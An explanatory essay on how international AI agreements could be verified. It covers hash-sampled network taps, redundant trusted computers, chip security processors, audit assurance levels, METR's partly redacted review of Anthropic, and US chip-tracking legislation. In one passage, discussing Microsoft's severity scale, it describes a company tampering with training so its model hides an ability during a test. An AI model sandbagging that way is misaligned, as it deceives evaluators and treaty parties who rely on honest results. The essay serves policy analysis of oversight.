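*Verifying International Agreements on AI* concentrates on projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months. Inspectors would check the Prover's declarations and look for undeclared chips and data centres. Cankaya's 2026 MIRI working paper, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, adds possible rules about use, such as a ban on covert influence campaigns. Cankaya thinks the hardest violation to detect would be secretly using an approved model for a banned purpose.

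The inspected company or government would usually own and run the data centre, where the chips do its work and hold its models and its customers' data. Moving the chips abroad would expose them to seizure by the host government. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) points out that a government leaving an agreement might seize any hardware on its territory. The report also discusses a neutral data centre that both sides could verify, but mainly as a place to carry out sensitive checks.

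### A whole country as the attacker

Scher and Thiergart assume that attempts to cheat come from well-resourced states, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* looks for methods that work even against states determined to hide violations. Cankaya assumes the attacker is a government working with all its country's companies and some of the world's best hackers. Under any of these assumptions, needing rare skill to exploit a flaw doesn't make the flaw less severe. The IAEA's assessors reason the same way.

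Cankaya also assumes that the Verifier might use the inspection to steal the Prover's models, code or training data. The equipment therefore has to protect each side from the other, as in warhead inspections.

Harack and colleagues are pessimistic about technology as well as politics. They assume that developers will be able to spread a training run across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, and that better algorithms may soon let each chip do much more. If they are right, a flaw that hides a few thousand chips will become more serious every year, even if the verification system stays the same. They also assume that militaries and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that a treaty might have to cover it.

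Cankaya places one important limit on the attacker by assuming that it wants to stay hidden. Unlike an openly hostile state, which could attack as often as it liked, a state that wants to seem honest has to succeed every time. Under a rule Cankaya takes from cryptography, such a state is deterred if the chance of detection multiplied by the loss from getting caught exceeds the expected gain from cheating.

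Suppose a government would gain 10 from a violation and lose 100 if caught. The Verifier then needs a detection probability above 10% to deter it. A flaw that cuts the probability from 90% to 50% leaves the government deterred, while one that cuts it from 15% to 5% doesn't. But nobody knows the real values, and a government that expected AI to give it a decisive military advantage might accept almost any loss.

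### How certain must the Verifier be?

Harack and colleagues treat this as a political question and don't give a required probability. They point out that no agreement in history has been perfectly verifiable, but that the negotiators of the treaty on intermediate-range missiles achieved rather high certainty by spending years on the details of a narrow subject.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes a perfect verification system that covers 80% of the Prover's computing hardware. It says that how much the Verifier should worry about the other 20% depends on why the parties made the agreement. It also depends on how many chips the Prover has. If the Prover has 1,000 AI chips, the uncovered fifth is 200, well short of the thousands that the paper counts as large-scale use. If it has 100,000, the uncovered fifth is 20,000.

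| Proposal | Assumed attacker | Confidence it aims for |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart | A well-resourced state | More confidence that the other side complies, with several methods reinforcing one another |
| Harack and colleagues | A state, under pessimistic assumptions about technology and secrecy | Whatever level negotiators choose, with checks they can make stricter or looser |
| *Verifying International Agreements on AI* | A state determined to hide violations | Six kinds of evidence, each of which could eventually verify compliance on its own |
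| Cankaya | A government and all its country's companies, acting covertly | Evasion is very likely to fail or too small to matter |

Cankaya's standard is close to the "militarily significant" test for missile treaties and is just as flexible. AI has no agreed threshold like the IAEA's 8 kg of plutonium, and Cankaya asks readers what scale of secret training or use would be consequential.

### Six layers of evidence

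Designers who can't rule out flaws try to limit what any one of them can do. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes six layers of evidence:

1. Security features inside AI chips record what the chips do.
2. Devices called network taps intercept the data that passes between chips.
3. Sensors measure physical signs of activity, such as electricity use.
4. Whistleblower programmes encourage staff to report violations.
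5. Inspectors interview staff.
6. Intelligence agencies look for violations by their own methods.

A flaw in the chips would still leave five other ways to notice a violation, but the layers are only "largely independent". Whistleblowing and interviews both depend on staff who may be loyal to their government or afraid of it, so both fail if few people know about a violation and all of them keep quiet. The layers that use people are the closest to ready. According to the paper, states will probably be able to get around the technical ones until researchers make substantial progress.

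Harack and colleagues suggest adding measurements of heat, sound and power use to catch discrepancies in the main records. A cheater would have to falsify each extra source too, but each source might also reveal the Prover's secrets. They think designers can reduce this risk by sharing only totals, or by analysing the measurements where neither side can see them.

### Checking a random sample

Cankaya's system doesn't try to examine everything a data centre does. It would record all the traffic on certain links and check a little of it later:

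1. A network tap calculates a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of each portion of traffic. The Verifier receives only the hashes.
2. The Prover keeps the original data, or a way to reproduce it exactly.
3. The Verifier later picks some of the hashes at random.
4. The Prover supplies the matching data to a small group of isolated computers inside its own data centre. If it can't, it fails the check.
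5. The computers repeat the declared AI task, compare the results and look for forbidden uses.
6. If they find no problem, they release little more than the hashes they checked.

The Prover can't replace the data after learning which portion the Verifier has picked, because the hash would no longer match. The Verifier can also recheck old records with better software, so a cheating Prover would have to guess what future inspectors might recognise.

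As with warhead inspections under New START, sampling works best against large violations. If the Verifier checked one task in 100,000, a state that ran a million forbidden tasks would have about a 0.005% chance that none of them were checked, compared with 99% for a state that ran 1,000. Inspectors would also have to recognise a forbidden task when they checked it, which is harder when the rule concerns the purpose of a conversation than when it concerns the size of a training run.

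The same arithmetic applies to hardware. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes adding a secure processor to each AI chip, inside a tamper-resistant enclosure, to report or restrict what the chip does. Before these devices left the factory, inspectors would take about one in 1,000 for extensive testing. If someone had secretly compromised 1,000 devices, the sample would have a 63% chance of including at least one. This figure and the others below are calculated as 1 − 0.999ⁿ, where n is the number of compromised devices.

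| Compromised devices | Chance that the sample includes at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 5,000 | 99% |

Aarne and Petrie also give rough estimates of how many compromised devices different violations would take. Breaking rules on AI development would take a large number, while breaking rules on how people use a finished model might take only a few. Getting a powerful model out of the monitored system might take just one. Factory sampling would therefore be fairly good protection against secret training but almost none against someone getting a model out. They also propose cameras and inspectors in the factories, random allocation of devices to customers, and tracking of chips after they leave.

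### Doing the same calculation more than once

Cankaya's isolated computers would come from at least three sources: one the Prover trusts, one the Verifier trusts and a third party. The computers would all run the same task, and no result would leave the room unless they all matched. A flaw in one computer would then cause a mismatch instead of letting a violation pass.

This protection fails if all three computers share the flaw, so Cankaya wants them to come from different suppliers and share as little software as possible. Aarne and Petrie suggest something similar for the processors attached to AI chips. Two rival groups of countries would each make one, and the device would lock if the two processors' outputs differed. Both groups would still need to trust the enclosure around the part that compares the outputs. Aarne and Petrie guess that this duplication might raise the cost of the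 security measures from, say, 5% to 10% of the chip's cost.

Repeating calculations can also produce false alarms. A mismatch might come from cheating, a software error or a cosmic ray that changed one bit of memory. Detection would deter nobody if a cheater could blame every mismatch on a malfunction. But Cankaya warns that treating every technical error as a violation would quickly destroy the agreement. The system would screen millions of tasks a day, so if one honest task in a million failed by accident, the Verifier would have at least one false alarm to investigate every day.

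Cankaya recommends testing the system to learn which errors are common, and agreeing beforehand on how an investigation would proceed. The working paper calls for a limit on how often the isolated computers may disagree, because a deliberate fault could also leak a small amount of information to the Verifier. It doesn't set a target for false alarms like the IAEA's 1%.

### Do any of the proposals grade flaws?

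None of these reports includes a severity scale for flaws among its main proposals. Scher and Thiergart estimate how feasible each method is and how long it might take to develop. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists each layer's weaknesses and the research needed to fix them. Both help in deciding what to build, but an inspector who found a fault in a working network tap would still have to decide whether last month's results were reliable.

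Aarne and Petrie come closest to a severity scale by connecting the number of compromised chips to what someone could do with them. Their categories are broad, though, and "a large number" doesn't specify a threshold.

Harack and colleagues suggest publishing designs and paying anyone who finds an important flaw. The programme's organisers would need a way to decide which flaws were important. They would also need to treat the data centre's owner as a possible attacker, unlike the chipmakers that leave physical attacks out of scope.

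Companies that sell AI products do have severity scales. Microsoft publishes one for AI systems and uses it to rank reports from researchers. Microsoft also considers how easy a flaw is to exploit.

| Flaw | Who suffers | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| Injected instructions make an AI system give away another user's data, without that user doing anything | Another user | Critical |
| Someone copies a confidential model by questioning it | The model's owner | Critical |
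| Tampering with training affects decisions about other people | Other users | Critical |
| Tampering with training affects only the person who did it | Nobody else | Low |
| Someone reveals the standing instructions given to a model | – | Out of scope |

Microsoft's scale treats users and the owners of data or models as the victims, which makes sense for a company protecting its customers. In an inspection, a company might alter its own model's training so that the model hides an ability during a test. This would harm the other countries in the agreement, which the scale does not cover. An analyst who looked only at who used the model might even conclude that the tampering affected only the attacker and give it the lowest rating.

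The scale is a better guide to the harm an inspection could do to an honest company. Microsoft's rating for the theft of a confidential model suggests how seriously a company would take inspection equipment that leaked its model. However, that rating covers only theft by querying the model. Microsoft assesses other methods of theft under its ordinary security categories.

### Audits that allow for deception

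An AI company can also let outside auditors examine its safety practices without a treaty. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four AI Assurance Levels for these audits. At the lower levels, auditors rely more on what the company tells them. At level 4, they could rule out "materially significant deception" by the company.

Brundage and colleagues describe level 1 as the peak of current practice and recommend it as a starting point for companies with advanced models. Level 2, their near-term goal for the leading developers, would give auditors more access to confidential information and let them rely less on the company's statements. They consider levels 3 and 4 not yet technically or organisationally feasible. By their account, then, nobody can yet carry out an audit that would reliably expose a company determined to deceive.

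The levels rate the audit, unlike the PCAOB's grades, which rate the company. A safe company could therefore have a level 1 audit, and a level 4 audit could find serious problems. But the levels don't rank individual flaws in an audit. Brundage and colleagues would have a new body modelled on the PCAOB supervise auditors.

They also want an audit's conclusions to lapse automatically when the facts behind them change, since a company may update its models within days of an audit.

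### What Anthropic redacted

In 2026, METR, an independent evaluator, carried out an unusually detailed outside review of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews, reviewed internal data, and took no payment. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but said that anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast wouldn't be surprising.

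Readers can check only part of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative for its conclusions. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible, because competitors would value details of how a leading company speeds up its research. But a company that wanted to hide something embarrassing could give the same reason. Unlike the Norwegian inspectors at the British site, METR saw the evidence, and the redactions only kept it from the public.

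The agreement between METR and Anthropic also protected readers in some ways. METR could share its highest-level conclusions about risk, and it could say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. But METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently, and outsiders can't check.

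Anthropic had the right to redact, but METR still disagreed with it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Less redaction is possible. Earlier in 2026, METR examined the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. That study was about a different question, and the answer may have been less useful to competitors.

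### Can hardware do the checking?

Optimists think governments could have working hardware within a few years. Harack and colleagues think governments that make a serious effort can verify rules on what data centres compute, partly by installing purpose-built devices. Scher and Thiergart think one version of the secure processor could take less than two years to design and test, and that engineers could then add it to existing chips. Aarne and Petrie think very high assurance is probably achievable, given enough time.

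Cankaya is much more doubtful about building complex chips that two rival countries could both trust, and advises researchers to give this very low priority. Nuclear arms-control researchers have tried to build mutually trusted electronics for three decades, Cankaya writes, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. Cankaya instead proposes that each side use its own trusted computers and that the two sides compare results. They would share only simple parts that both could inspect, such as the glass splitters that copy a signal from one optical fibre to two.

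Cankaya hopes that a hardware verification system could be ready in weeks or months and cost less than a tenth as much as the equipment it monitors. These are design goals, and the paper is a draft in which Cankaya asks experts to find mistakes. Cankaya doesn't expect seals and other tamper protection to be enough by themselves, so the design also relies on cameras, sensors or guards to watch the equipment continuously.

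Scher and Thiergart suggest giving inspectors more access to compensate for weaker technology. Inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras without waiting for a new processor. The Prover would have to accept more intrusion, which a government might find harder to agree to than a sealed box.

### Tracking chips in the United States

American lawmakers have taken up the simplest of these problems, locating the chips. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, aims to stop the smuggling of advanced AI chips to China. According to Legis1, the Commerce Department would have 180 days after the bill became law to require a way of verifying a chip's location before export. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in March 2026.

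The draft would allow inspections of facilities, statements from companies or signals from the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). These options don't protect equally against a dishonest owner, who could lie in a statement. A signal is harder to fake, but Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could make it report a false location. As with smart cards, a flaw that exposed the key would matter more if the attack were easy to repeat on other chips.

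The Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the bill, said that representatives of Nvidia, a member of the association, had told him privately that the company could do the tracking. Newsroom America notes that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, objects that trade associations oppose using the technology and then cite its lack of use as evidence against it. The associations still have a point about testing, since a method that works for honest customers might not work against smugglers who control the chips.

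By early December 2026, the bill was close to passing as part of the annual defence bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed on 3 December to include it, giving congressional leaders the last approval they needed. Three days earlier, Nvidia had announced that it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to use software that can track its processors for US government audits. But a chip that reports its location correctly could still be used for a forbidden training run.
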